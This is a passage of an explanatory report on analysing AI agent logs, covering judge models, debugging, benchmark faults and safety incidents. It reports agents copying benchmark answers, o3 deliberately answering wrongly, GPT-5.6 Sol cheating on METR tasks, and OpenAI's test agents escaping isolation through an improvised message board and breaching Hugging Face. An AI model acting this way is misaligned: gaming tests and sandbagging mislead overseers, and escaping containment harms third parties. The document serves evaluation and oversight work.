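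In a validation on 400 samples, the judge scored 0.998 out of 1 on a measure that combines missed refusals and false alarms, and it chose the correct one of the four categories 99% of the time. The paper names GPT-5 as the judge but attributes the score to Sonnet 4, so it is unclear which model achieved it. When Dubois and colleagues reviewed the results, they noticed that some agents gave up and claimed the challenge was unsolvable, so they widened the definition of indirect refusal to include this. The validation had not caught the omission because it measured only whether the judge applied the definition as the researcher did.

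Kirgis and colleagues propose four principles that help an analyst decide how much evidence is enough.

- Choose a validity target. An analysis can ask whether a score reflects ability, whether that ability will carry over to real use, or whether the agent did something dangerous. Someone looking for deleted databases needs only a few confirmed cases, so the scanner should miss as little as possible, and a person can weed out false alarms. An estimate of how a behaviour affects success requires both kinds of error to be low.
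- Check that the log is complete enough. Besides the full instructions, which a charge of cheating requires, the log needs the outcome of each run, because nobody can relate a behaviour to success without it.
- Validate the labels against people. The runs used for this should be different from those used to write the rubric. Dubois and colleagues compared their revised judge with the same validation set that had prompted the revision, so that comparison was no longer independent.
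- Relate the labels to outcomes. If nearly all shortcuts occur in failed runs, they have done little to inflate the score. If they occur mostly in successful runs, the analyst can compare success rates with and without them, but needs an experiment to show cause and effect.

### When most alarms are false

A judge model can be right most of the time and still raise mostly false alarms if the behaviour it looks for is rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 runs contain misconduct. A judge that catches 90% of the misconduct and wrongly flags 5% of the other runs would flag 9 runs correctly and about 50 wrongly.

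| | Misconduct | No misconduct | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9 | about 50 | about 59 |
| Not flagged | 1 | about 940 | about 941 |
| Total | 10 | 990 | 1,000 |

Only about 15% of the flags are right. The judge is still useful for choosing which logs to read, because a person who reads the flagged 6% finds nine of the ten cases. But someone who counted every flag as a real case would put misconduct at 5.9% of runs, about six times the true rate.

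Catching the tenth case would raise the share of correct flags only to 17%. Reducing wrong flags from 5% to 1% would raise it to nearly half. Rechecking the flagged runs with the same judge would also help if its mistakes were random, but a judge often repeats its mistakes on the same passage.

The 5% false-positive rate is hard to measure. If a person checks 100 innocent runs and finds that the judge wrongly flagged five, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 11%. The share of flags that are correct would then be between 31% and 8%. The missed case is even harder to find, because someone who reads 100 randomly chosen unflagged runs has about a one in nine chance of seeing it.

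Real judges can do much worse than the one in this example. Kirgis and colleagues asked two models which of 50 tasks in a customer-service benchmark were faulty, then compared the answers with their own manual check, which found 25 faulty tasks.

| Reviewer | Tasks flagged | Flags that matched the manual check | Faulty tasks found |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35 | 66% | 92% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 33 | 73% | 96% |
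| A separate human review at Amazon | 24 | 83% | 80% |

GPT-5 wrongly flagged 12 of the 25 sound tasks (48%). Two thirds of its flags were still correct because half the tasks were faulty. With the same error rates, it would raise about 9 correct flags and 475 false ones in the misconduct example, so about 2% of its flags would be correct. An analyst who validates a judge on equal numbers of good and bad cases therefore has to recalculate the share of correct flags using the proportion of bad cases expected in practice.

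The manual check is also an imperfect standard. Kirgis and colleagues did it after they had an initial set of automated results, which may have influenced them, and the reviewers at Amazon disagreed with them on 9 of the 50 tasks. Judging whether a task is faulty is harder than judging whether an agent refused, so these error rates may not apply to simpler judgements.

### Do judge models just move the problem?

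These errors support an objection that Kirgis and colleagues discuss themselves. People turned to logs because scores were unreliable, but a language model's labels for those logs may be unreliable too. Someone then has to evaluate the model, and perhaps the method used to evaluate it. Having a leading model read million-token logs several times is also expensive, and the money might be better spent on more test runs.

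Kirgis and colleagues reply that looking for one behaviour in a fixed text is much easier than acting coherently for thousands of steps, so a model that performs poorly as an agent can still judge logs competently. They add that the judge reads the full log only a few times while the analyst refines the rubric, and that the analyst learns more from reading a few logs closely than from additional runs. They claim only that log analysis gives useful information that outcomes can't, not that it is sufficient.

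The paper's own test supports using judges to find cases to check. The two judges missed only one or two of the 25 faulty tasks, and people could then review what they had flagged. The test doesn't support using a judge's unchecked labels as measurements. The argument about cost is plausible, but the paper doesn't measure it. Several of its co-authors work at Meridian Labs or Transluce, which make Scout and Docent, so they have a stake in such tools.

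Pilditch and colleagues worry instead that judge models give analysts too many choices, and they warn that model-assisted analysis could end up "replacing unread transcripts with unverifiable claims". An analyst picks the model, the rubric, the unit to label (a tool call, a message or a whole run) and the statistics. Each choice may be defensible, but someone who tries several combinations can reach a finding that another analyst wouldn't reproduce. In the research run, for example, a scanner that allowed several labels per output might have found more than two instances of hypothesising.

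They recommend fixing the categories before looking at the runs to be compared, and testing a rubric on different runs from those used to develop it. Transect stores the category definitions and individual judgements so that others can inspect them. It can also replace the category names with neutral codes while keeping the definitions. If this changes the labels more than an ordinary repeat does, the judge may be reacting to a name such as "Hypothesising" instead of its definition.

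Adding more model judges does not replace human labels. GPT-5 and Sonnet 4.5 both flagged 29 of the 50 customer-service tasks, but the manual check found that at least six of those were sound. Two models can make the same mistake, particularly if they respond to the same misleading passage.

### Writing a log down once

Organisations may have to search the same logs repeatedly, for example when an incident leads to a new rule and they want to know whether earlier runs broke it. Having a judge reread every log for every rule quickly becomes expensive. *Write Once, Check Many* (Nagarajan, Panesar and colleagues, 2026) tested a cheaper method. One model, the writer, reads each log once and produces a ledger, a short factual account of the agent's actions and their results. Another model, the reader, later uses only the ledger to check whether the run broke each new rule.

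The writer never sees the rules, so can't select facts for the ledger to suit a particular rule. Nagarajan and colleagues used 900 runs from three benchmarks, and a script checked the tool results to determine whether each run had broken each rule. The reader gave every run a suspicion score. The researchers measured accuracy as the probability that a run that broke the rule scores higher than one that didn't. On this measure, 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

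On four of eight sets of rules, a 12-billion-parameter model was significantly more accurate when it wrote and read prose ledgers than when it reread the logs. The other four sets showed no significant difference. The advantage was clearest for a rule against emailing anyone the user hadn't mentioned, where the model scored 0.84 with ledgers and 0.59 when rereading. A 31-billion-parameter model that reread the logs scored 0.63 on that rule, but it scored higher than the smaller model with ledgers on some other sets.

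The relevant action is probably easier to find in a shorter text. Adding the full action log to the ledger didn't improve accuracy on any rule set tested this way and lowered it on two. When the 12-billion-parameter model listed the relevant actions from the full log before deciding, the ledger no longer had a significant advantage, but the model had to make a new list for every rule.

The savings depend on the number of rules. In the benchmark with the longest logs, the costs per run, including writing the ledger, were as follows.

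| Rules checked separately | Tokens with a ledger | Tokens with rereading |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34,000 | 30,100 |
| 8 | 45,000 to 50,000 | 240,000 |

The ledger uses more tokens than rereading the log for a single check, makes up the difference by the second, and uses about a fifth as many for eight. On a benchmark with much shorter logs, it used a little under half as many for seven checks. These figures assume that the rules arrive one at a time. In another test, when ten rules were put into one call, rereading used about as few tokens as the ledger and was about as accurate. The comparison also counts input and output tokens equally, although providers usually charge more for output, so it understates the cost of writing the ledger.

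A more accurate reader still raises false alarms. With both set to flag at most 10% of runs without violations, the ledger reader caught 60% of violations of rules that combine several facts, while the larger rereading model caught 45%. In the earlier example, with 10 cases in 1,000 runs, the ledger reader would raise six true alarms and up to 99 false ones.

Ledgers, like the summaries that agents write during compaction, lose information because the writer has to decide what matters before knowing what will be asked. In one ledger with fixed sections, the writer reduced ten purchases to a single line and left out an amount that a spending rule depended on. Prose ledgers kept the recipient, amount or file together with its action in 71% of the cases checked, compared with 30% for ledgers with fixed sections.

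The losses were worst when the evidence was in long file contents or command outputs. On runs where agents operated a computer, the prose ledger scored 0.77 at detecting sabotage, compared with 0.90 for rereading. Rereading also did better on rules about what a message said. In a benchmark where the user could also operate tools, ledgers often left out who had taken an action, so the reader blamed the agent for things the user had done.

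If the log already records the arguments of every tool call, a simple script that lists them takes even less compute. The script was more accurate than the ledger on rules about single actions, but it scored near chance on rules that required counting orders or adding up amounts.

Nagarajan and colleagues did not test agents that try to hide evidence from the writer. They advise organisations to keep the original logs, since every later check will miss any fact the ledger leaves out. They also advise having a person read the original log before any serious decision.

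## Finding and fixing faults in agent products

A judge model or a customer's complaint can alert a developer to a bad run. The developer then has to decide whether to change the model, the harness, a stored memory or a tool, each of which needs a different kind of repair.

### One failure, debugged twice

In another invented example, the shop owner asks an agent to rewrite the descriptions of 400 products and adds "don't change any prices". Hours later the descriptions are done, but 30 products near the end of the list have new prices. There are at least five possible causes:

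- The model had the instruction and disregarded it.
- The harness lost the instruction during compaction.
- Another instruction, perhaps in the system prompt, conflicted with it.
- A memory from an earlier session misled the model.
- The tool that updates listings changed the prices by itself.

The developer first looks only at the chat display. It shows the owner's instruction, hundreds of notices such as "Updated listing 371", and a final message that the work is finished. This establishes that the owner gave the instruction and never withdrew it, but it doesn't rule out any of the five causes. Asking the agent wouldn't help much. It would probably apologise for overlooking the instruction, but it could write that apology whatever the cause was, because the question mentions the instruction.

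The developer then opens a log that contains every full request, and finds that the first price changed at call 212.

| Possible cause | What would rule it out | What the developer finds |
|---|---|---|
| Tool fault | The model's own tool request contains the new price | It does |
| Model disregarded the instruction | The instruction is missing from the context of call 212 | It is missing |
| Lost constraint | The instruction is in the context of call 212 | It isn't, because the summary written after call 140 left it out |
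| Conflicting instruction | No instruction in the context, apart from memories, concerns prices | None does |
| Stale memory | No memory in the context concerns prices | One from June does: "The owner wants prices to end in .99" |

Two causes are left, the lost constraint and the stale memory, and more reading won't show which of them mattered.

In *Evidence-First Agentic Verification*, Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues (2026) measured how much a judge model improves when it sees more than the agent's final response. They planted 13 kinds of failure in a personal assistant's runs and paired each faulty run with a clean one. When a judge called Autorubric saw only the final response, it flagged 51% of the faulty runs and 68% of the clean ones. With the full log, it flagged 84% of the faulty runs and 13% of the clean ones.

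Some faults could not be reliably detected from the log alone. For faults where the agent's claims didn't match the files and data it left behind, Autorubric flagged clean runs more often than faulty ones, even with the log. Sauron, which Sanayei and colleagues built, also inspects those files and data. It caught 97% of all the planted failures, with 2% false alarms. The shop's developer should likewise check both the product database and the tool's own report.

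### Testing a suspect by replay

The developer can replay call 212 to decide between the two remaining causes. They first resend the logged request unchanged to see how often the model proposes a new price, then change one part of the request and repeat the test. The harness records the model's proposals without running the tool, so the test does not affect the shop.

Each alteration should be as small as possible. The missing instruction should go in the summary, where compaction should have kept it, because at the end of the context it would be more prominent than it ever was in the session. A neutral note, like the houseplant memory in Hagar's experiment, can replace the memory about prices. Twenty replays of each version might give these invented results.

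| Replays in which the model changed a price | Memory about prices | Neutral memory |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction missing | 14 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
| Instruction restored | 1 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

The failure depends on both causes together. If an alteration had no effect, a split as uneven as 14 to 1 would occur about once in 50,000 tries, while the difference between 1 and 0 is well within chance. A developer who tested only the instruction would have found a working fix and stopped. The old memory could then change prices in any later session where the owner didn't forbid it. Removing only the memory would leave in place a compaction step that loses other instructions.

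A few replays are rarely enough to show that an alteration made a difference. Suppose the original version fails in two of three replays and the altered version fails in none of three. If the alteration had no effect, both failures would still occur in the original one time in five. Rare failures need many more replays. If a failure occurs in 10% of runs and the alteration prevents it, 20 replays of each version would typically produce two failures in the original and none in the altered version, a split that happens by chance about one time in four. With 50 replays of each, the typical result is five failures to none, and the probability of that split by chance falls to about 3%. A developer who tries many alterations should also expect some to look effective by luck.

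Replaying one call shows only what the model would do next. With the instruction restored, the agent might leave prices alone at call 212 and change them at call 230. To check for this, the developer has to continue the run, which may require tool results that the log doesn't contain.

### Rerunning only what a change affects

In an ordinary agent loop, each call receives most of what came before it. A correction to the summary after call 140 could therefore affect every later call, and the developer would have to rerun them all. Rosen and Rosen (2026), in *From Agent Loops to Deterministic Graphs*, propose dividing the work into steps that declare in advance which earlier results they use. They call this execution lineage. The software computes an identifier for each step:

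identifier = hash(the step's specification, its inputs, the identifiers of the steps it depends on)

The software reuses the stored result unless the identifier has changed, in which case it reruns the step and everything that depends on it. Suppose the shop's search for double charges had three steps: fetch the payments, look for duplicates, and write a report. Changing the report's layout would rerun only the last step, but raising the limit on how many payments the model receives would rerun the last two.

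Rosen and Rosen tested this on a policy memo about expanding remote medical care. In one test, they changed material on staff recruitment that the memo did not depend on, and their system left the memo untouched in all three runs. An ordinary agent rewrote the memo every time. It added the recruitment material in two of three runs, and in all three when it was told what had changed. In the other test, they edited a list of criteria that the memo did depend on. Every version of the memo met the new criteria, but their system took 74 seconds, compared with 31 and 39 for the ordinary agents.

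Three runs per version is very few, and both authors work at ThruWire, a software company. Their system also received a map of the dependencies that the ordinary agents lacked, so the design almost guaranteed that it would leave the unrelated memo alone. The system helps with debugging because unaffected steps can't vary at random between two runs, which leaves fewer differences to explain. But someone has to define the steps beforehand, which is easier for a regular report than for an open-ended coding session.

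### How often software names the right step

The shop's developer could start from a visible symptom, the changed price, but many failures are harder to locate. Researchers have tried to automate the search. The Who&When benchmark contains 184 failed runs in which people marked the agent and the step responsible. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested three methods on it. A model read the whole log at once, read it step by step, or repeatedly chose which half contained the error. The highest accuracy was 53.5% for identifying the agent and 14.2% for identifying the step.

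Those numbers are out of date. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested the same three methods with newer models, and the halving method found up to 37.5% of the steps. The paper's own method, also called DeFA, found 52.7% of the steps and 72.3% of the agents, the highest of the eight methods compared.

DeFA first maps which earlier results each step used. It then marks suspicious steps, traces how later steps passed on or corrected their errors, and uses a model to judge which correction would have made the run succeed. In one run, the agents had to count the films that appeared in two rankings. One agent retrieved a ranking at step 12. At step 16, another agent left out the film in tenth place, and at step 19 the system answered five instead of six. The retrieved ranking was correct, so DeFA attributed the failure to step 16, as the human annotators had.

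Scores on this task depend heavily on what counts as the responsible step. DeFA looks for the earliest error whose correction would have made the run succeed. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, blame a later checker if its job was to catch the error. If one agent invents a fact and a checking agent approves it, the two definitions select different steps, although correcting either could have made the run succeed.

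Some failures have no single step after which success was impossible. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) studied a customer-service agent that often gave up and handed the customer to a human. They used replay to look for such a step and found one in only 66 of 596 failures. For the rest, the label by convention marks the point where the agent gave up, usually the end of the run. A rule that always picks the last step, without reading the log, was therefore right 67 to 96% of the time on their data. On the 66 confirmed cases, it did little better than chance. They recommend reporting how far a method beats the best rule of this kind, which would make high scores easier to interpret.

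Artificial errors also seem easier to find than natural ones. *ReCast* (2026) explains that a newer benchmark, Who&When Pro, uses successful runs that failed after an error was inserted. The same model, reading the whole log at once, found 17.9% of the faulty steps in Who&When and 69.7% in a sample from Pro. The benchmarks differ in other ways too, but DeFA's 80.3% on Pro is clearly less impressive than it looks. On a different set of tasks, some averaging 120 steps, *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) reports 34.1% for its method and 25.7% for a plain request to the same model.

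*TRAIL* (2025) presents a benchmark for finding every error in a run and naming its type. People marked 841 errors in 148 runs, spending 30 to 40 minutes on each. The runs come from SWE-bench and GAIA, a set of research questions. The best result was originally 11%, which *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes as a snapshot of 2025. Madvil, Dym and colleagues have since reported much higher scores in *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (2026), as have Sanayei and colleagues.

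| System | Location and type both right: GAIA / SWE-bench | Type score (1 is perfect): GAIA / SWE-bench |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, 2025 | 18% / 5% | 0.39 / 0.15 |
| Sauron, from Sanayei and colleagues | 44% / 10% | 0.53 / 0.68 |
| Madvil and colleagues | 62% / 64% | 0.55 / 0.70 |

The percentages for the two 2026 systems are not comparable. Sanayei and colleagues counted the share of marked errors that their system both located and named correctly. Madvil and colleagues at the evaluation company Deepchecks counted the share of their system's reported errors that were right. A system that reported one error correctly and missed all the others would score 100% on the Deepchecks measure. Both teams present their measure as TRAIL's own. They define their type scores in nearly the same way, and those scores are almost equal, so the systems are probably much closer than the percentages suggest.

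Running Sauron with its stronger model on all of TRAIL cost $841, or about $5.70 per run, less than half the $12.66 per run that TRAIL's annotators received. Sauron located 73% of the marked errors in GAIA and 43% of those in SWE-bench, but it often gave them the wrong type, so its percentages in the table are lower.

### What fuller logs add

Who&When's logs contain the agents' outputs but not their inputs. Chen and colleagues examined its 184 failures and judged that developers couldn't reliably trace at least 21% of them to their source using such logs. They then collected 220 failures with complete inputs, tool records and system configuration, and tested how well software could locate the faults with parts of the logs removed.

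| What the log contained | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 66% | 30% |
| No configuration or other metadata | 57% | 23% |
| No inputs | 56% | 19% |
| Neither | 54% | 17% |

This is good evidence that inputs help software diagnose a failure, because every row used the same failures and method. The software also had the correct answer to each task, which a developer may not have. Without that answer, the share of failures for which the software identified the right step fell from 30% to 26%, even with complete logs. Letting the software rerun the system from a suspected step raised the share from 30.3% to 33.3%, or about seven more of the 220 failures.

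Shah and Kathrotia also used the 240 simulated runs described earlier to test whether the exact step at fault could be identified from a log. The 120 faulty runs contained 20 examples of each of six kinds of fault.

| Log | Exact step found |
|---|---|
| Timing and type of each event (lifecycle) | 13 of 120 |
| Tool calls only | 20 of 120 |
| Transfer records | 118 of 120 |
| Transfer records without links between texts | 58 of 120 |
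| Transfer records without approvals and cache identifiers | 78 of 120 |
| Transfer records without before-and-after comparisons of rewritten text | 100 of 120 |

The links between texts mattered most. Ordinary code found 110 of the faults and missed only dropped constraints that couldn't be detected without a model to recognise a paraphrase. Writing a record takes microseconds, not counting the model call that checks for paraphrases. Shah and Kathrotia haven't measured what that call costs or how well it works on real failures.

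Shah and Kathrotia planted faults that their records were designed to catch, as they did for the detection scores. Transfer records would probably identify the compaction that dropped the shop owner's instruction, but they wouldn't identify the mistake in the film example, where the ranking reached the agent intact and the agent misread it. Shah and Kathrotia's 98% therefore can't be compared with DeFA's 53%. They also haven't tested the system on live agents.

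### Three harness faults in Claude Code

In March and April 2026, users complained that Claude Code had got worse. Anthropic traced the complaints to three changes to its products, including the limit on reply length described earlier. The company reports that its API was unaffected.

On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort, which affects how long the model thinks before answering, from high to medium. On high, the wait was sometimes so long that the screen seemed frozen. In internal tests, the model was slightly less intelligent on medium but much faster. Anthropic explained the change inside the product and later made the setting more visible, but most users stayed on medium. Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April.

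On 26 March, Anthropic changed Claude Code to save users money when they returned to a session after more than an hour. The harness was supposed to clear the model's old reasoning once, but a bug made it do so on every turn for the rest of the session. As a result, Claude Code kept working with less and less access to the reasons for what it had already done. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.

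| Change | What users noticed | Where a complete log would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Lower reasoning effort | Less intelligent answers | The settings sent with each request |
| Cleared reasoning | Forgetfulness, repetition, odd choices of tool | An instruction to discard old reasoning, repeated in every request |
| Limit on reply length | Worse code | The system prompt |

The harness sent the server an instruction to discard the old reasoning. A log of only the messages might therefore include reasoning that the model never received, and a reader could discover this only by seeing the instruction too.

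Although Anthropic could inspect all of this, it needed more than a week to find the bug. The bug affected only sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments made it hard to reproduce. One of them, a change in how the program displayed reasoning, hid the bug in most sessions even when staff tested the public version. Human and automated code reviews also missed the bug, as did several kinds of automated test. Opus 4.7 found it when Anthropic later had two of its models review the faulty code, but Opus 4.6 did not.

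Users' logs can also contain signs of such a decline. InfoQ (2026) describes an audit in which Stella Laurenzo analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files with 234,760 tool calls. She found that the agent had become more likely to edit without researching first, and that its reasoning had become shallower. These symptoms closely match Anthropic's account, though it doesn't confirm everything in her report. Session files can show that behaviour changed and when, but because three changes overlapped, it would be hard to tell from the files which one was responsible.

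Anthropic promised to have more of its staff use the public version, test every system prompt change broadly on each model, and release riskier changes gradually. Huo and colleagues observe that developers often inspect trajectories while debugging but rarely turn what they learn into automated tests, because the tools for viewing trajectories are usually separate from testing tools. For the shop's agent, such a test could compact a long conversation that contains the rule about prices and fail if the summary omits the rule.

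### Does better visibility lead to better products?

Practitioners who have improved their logs tend to be enthusiastic. Will Larson describes three stages at his company in *Building an internal agent*. Colleagues there report any disappointing behaviour as a bug, and the cause is often an ambiguous prompt that leads the agent to use its tools badly.

At first the agents wrote their logs to a cloud service. Larson had to sign in there whenever something went wrong, and many engineers didn't know where the logs were. Next, every run posted its configuration, the tools it had used and a link to its log in a shared chat channel, but answering basic questions still took a lot of searching. The company now uses a monitoring product from Datadog that displays each step of a run. Larson calls this "a massive improvement", though access is mostly limited to technical staff.

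He is convincing about the effort saved, but he doesn't report how many faults the team found or how quickly it fixed them at each stage. Anthropic's account has no comparison either, since nobody knows how long the search would have taken with poorer records. Teams also have less reason to write about detailed logs that didn't help them. The claim that better visibility improves products still rests mostly on cases like these and on practitioners' experience.

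Experiments support parts of the claim. Chen and colleagues showed that fuller logs help software find the responsible step. Deng and colleagues passed DeFA's diagnoses to Trace2Skill, a system that turns lessons from past runs into written guidance for later ones. Accuracy on later tasks was 6 to 15 percentage points higher than with Trace2Skill's usual method. Better diagnosis can therefore improve an agent, at least on benchmark tasks. However, the experiment changed how the software analysed the runs, not how much the log contained. In Sehgal and colleagues' controlled runs, repairing the harness saved a lot of work without making the answers more accurate, so measuring accuracy alone can miss part of the benefit.

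Researchers could test this directly by asking developers to repair agents with known faults, showing half the developers the chat display and the other half the full requests, and comparing how many faults each group repairs. They should also count the hours spent reading, because full requests take much longer to read than a chat.

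## What logs reveal in safety evaluations and incidents

Most agent benchmarks report only whether an agent passed or failed each task, and companies use those scores to decide whether a model is ready for release or for a particular job. Kirgis and colleagues argue that a score alone doesn't show whether it reflects the agent's ability, whether that ability will carry over to real use, or whether the agent reached its result safely. They read hundreds of logs from public benchmarks and compared what they found with reports from organisations that test AI models.

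### What a pass or a fail leaves out

A benchmark score overstates an agent's ability if the agent looked up the benchmark's answers. In several cases, web-browsing agents that were supposed to research factual questions came across a public copy of the benchmark's data. They noted in their reasoning that they had found "a benchmark for testing AI systems", then copied the answers.

Scores can also be too low. A scoring bug in HCAST, a set of software tasks, understated the performance of Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 16%. Occasionally a model fails on purpose. During one test, OpenAI's o3 reasoned that it should answer physics questions incorrectly because doing too well would count against it.

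An accurate benchmark score may still be a poor guide to performance in real use. Kirgis and colleagues cite a finding that software maintainers would reject nearly half of the SWE-bench solutions that pass the benchmark's tests, often because the code is hard to read or ignores the project's conventions. Maintainers can judge this from the finished code, without logs. Logs matter more when a token limit ends the run. In one set of cybersecurity tests, agents kept improving as they used more tokens, up to 50 million. An agent that fails with a small token allowance might therefore succeed with a larger one, and the log shows whether it gave up or ran out of tokens.

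Safety is the easiest of the three to overlook, because nobody has a reason to look further when a run succeeds. In a study of web agents that managed code repositories and online purchases under a written policy, nearly 40% of the successful tasks included a policy violation. Scores can also hide how serious a failure was, since a coding agent that makes a small syntax error and one that deletes a whole branch of a project both score zero.

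### A benchmark with 25 faulty tasks

Kirgis and colleagues tested their argument on τ-Bench Airline, the customer-service benchmark whose tasks they had asked judge models to check. In each task, an agent talks to a simulated customer, looks up and changes bookings in a database, and must follow the airline's written policy. They used runs from 13 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro.

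The score was the share of tasks on which an agent succeeded in all five attempts. An agent that succeeds on a task 90% of the time has only a 59% chance of doing so five times in a row (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59).

They began with the logs of tasks that almost no agent passed and tasks that more capable agents failed more often than less capable ones. The second pattern is suspicious because a more capable agent should follow the policy more closely, which makes it fail if the answer key contradicts the policy. They judged 25 of the 50 tasks faulty, and these fall into three groups.

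| Fault | Tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The answer key contradicts the airline's policy | 9 | The key requires a cancellation that the policy forbids |
| The simulated customer's instructions are ambiguous | 8 | The customer doesn't specify which booking to cancel |
| The database, a tool or the grading is wrong | 8 | A tool for upgrading a seat changes only the price |

Removing these tasks raised the average score across the 13 models from 20.8% to 40.0%. The published benchmark had therefore understated the agents' reliability on the sound tasks by about half.

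The evidence that the excluded tasks were faulty is in the descriptions of the individual tasks and in the separate review at Amazon, which largely agreed. The size of the rise doesn't prove it. If all 50 tasks averaged 20.8% and the 25 remaining ones averaged 40.0%, the excluded ones averaged 1.6% (2 × 20.8 − 40.0). Removing 25 tasks that were merely very hard would have raised the average by almost as much, and no choice of 25 tasks could have raised it above 41.6%.

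The judge models also checked only failed runs, to see whether the benchmark had caused the failure. They would have missed any fault that lets an agent pass when it should fail, so 40.0% may be somewhat too high.

### Equal scores, unequal resistance to pressure

Real customers will try to talk an agent into breaking the rules. In 13 of the 25 sound tasks, the simulated customer was told to try this, for example by inventing a justification or by asking again after a refusal. Kirgis and colleagues used a judge model to find the runs in which the agent granted an improper credit, refund or upgrade. They counted only violations that followed pressure from the customer and gave the customer what he or she had asked for.

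Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4 Turbo had roughly equal scores, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in. This is possible because every failure lowers the score by the same amount, even though the airline would care a great deal whether an agent refused a change the customer was entitled to or paid out money it should have kept.

Kirgis and colleagues conclude that some of these models would probably "degrade catastrophically" with hostile users. That is a strong claim to base on a judge model's labels and 13 tasks with a simulated customer. But the result does show that the score can't be used to choose between two agents if resistance to pressure matters.

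### Three time horizons for one model

The faults in τ-Bench made agents look worse than they were. In June 2026, METR (2026), which measures what AI models can do, had the opposite problem with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

METR estimates a model's time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time. It measures length by how long the task takes a skilled person. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same kind of harness. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

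| How METR treats runs with detected cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leaves them out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | more than 270 hours | not given |

One set of runs can produce such different numbers because the result depends on how cheating is counted. Suppose a model attempts eight tasks that each take a person 16 hours. It solves two honestly, fails two and cheats on four. Its success rate is 25% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if those runs are left out, and 75% if cheating counts as success. Its time horizon is therefore below, about, or above 16 hours, respectively.

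None of the three ways of handling runs with cheating is clearly right. Counting them as failures assumes that the model couldn't have solved the task honestly, which is unknown because it didn't try. Leaving them out removed all the data for several of the longest and most informative tasks, which is why the upper end of the interval is 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work. Counting them as successes credits the model with work it didn't do. Any cheating that METR failed to detect counts as success in all three.

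Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* puts GPT-5.6 Sol about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos at the lowest figure, 11.3 hours. The 270-hour figure would put it far ahead of both. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. It judged that the model was not far beyond its rivals, based on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared.

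An automatic grader scores a submission that passes by exploiting a bug the same as any other pass. If METR had not inspected the runs, it would have had only the figure of more than 270 hours and no sign that anything was wrong with it.

METR was somewhat reassured that the misbehaviour was so easy to see, because this suggested that OpenAI would also catch something worse. METR would worry more if a future model showed far fewer signs of misbehaviour, because that model might have learned to avoid detection. If a log shows no visible cheating, the model may have behaved well or hidden what it did, and METR notes that a test before release can't determine which.

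### How OpenAI found out about the attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents at OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which an agent must break into a program through one specified flaw and retrieve a hidden piece of text as proof. OpenAI had meant to isolate them from the internet and from each other, but about 1,200 of them exchanged messages on a board they improvised inside an OpenAI server for software packages, and about 700 joined the attack.

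This incident is a hard test of record-keeping because OpenAI had unusually good records. It stored transcripts of the agents' actions together with their reasoning. But according to OpenAI's technical report of 26 August, signals other than the transcripts alerted its staff, and some came late.

| What the agents did | Date | Who noticed, and how | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posted the first message on the package server | 12 May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using the board, around 26 May | About two weeks |
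| Gained administrator access to the server | 26 June | OpenAI's responders found it on 5 July, after the server had failed | Nine days |
| Entered Hugging Face's systems | 11 July | Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July | Two days |
| The same intrusion, now traced to OpenAI | 11 July | OpenAI and Hugging Face compared stolen credentials on 20 July | Nine days |
| Took over parts of OpenAI's own infrastructure | 19 July | An OpenAI monitoring tool flagged unusual account activity | Same day |

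OpenAI had an earlier chance to stop the test. On 27 June, a monitoring tool detected scanning on the internal network. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and saw that the agents were using the package server as a message board. The on-call staff advised that the evaluation didn't need to be stopped. A week later, the agents' heavy use brought the server down.

OpenAI rebuilt the server and resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. According to the report, the leaders responsible for incident response still didn't know about the message board or understand its significance. By the next day, agents had set up a new board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says OpenAI missed several warnings and failed to act on them. The 27 June episode was a failure to act, because the people who looked into it had the right information and chose to let the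 test continue.

The link to Hugging Face was discovered partly by luck. Hugging Face announced an intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI contacted it the next day, but as a customer worried about its own data. The alert of 19 July concerned activity inside OpenAI that was not part of the attack on Hugging Face. While investigating that alert, responders found Hugging Face login credentials among files the agents had stored on an outside service, and warned Hugging Face.

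Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of those credentials during its own investigation. It had also found the address of OpenAI's server in that investigation. Willison (2026) writes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that his favourite detail of the affair is that OpenAI discovered its responsibility when it asked for credentials to be revoked and heard that they already had been.

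Hugging Face knew which credentials an intruder had used, and OpenAI knew which credentials its agents had collected. Neither company could have connected the two so quickly from its own records. The agents' transcripts described the attack in detail as it happened, but they didn't help anyone detect it because nobody was reading them.

OpenAI now has a system that automatically checks the stored reasoning and actions. OpenAI claims it would have alerted the company's security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, since the agents wrote openly about their plans. But OpenAI developed the system with knowledge of the incident, and the report doesn't give its false alarm rate. An earlier alert would have helped only if someone had acted on it, and no one did on 27 June.

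### What the transcripts showed afterwards

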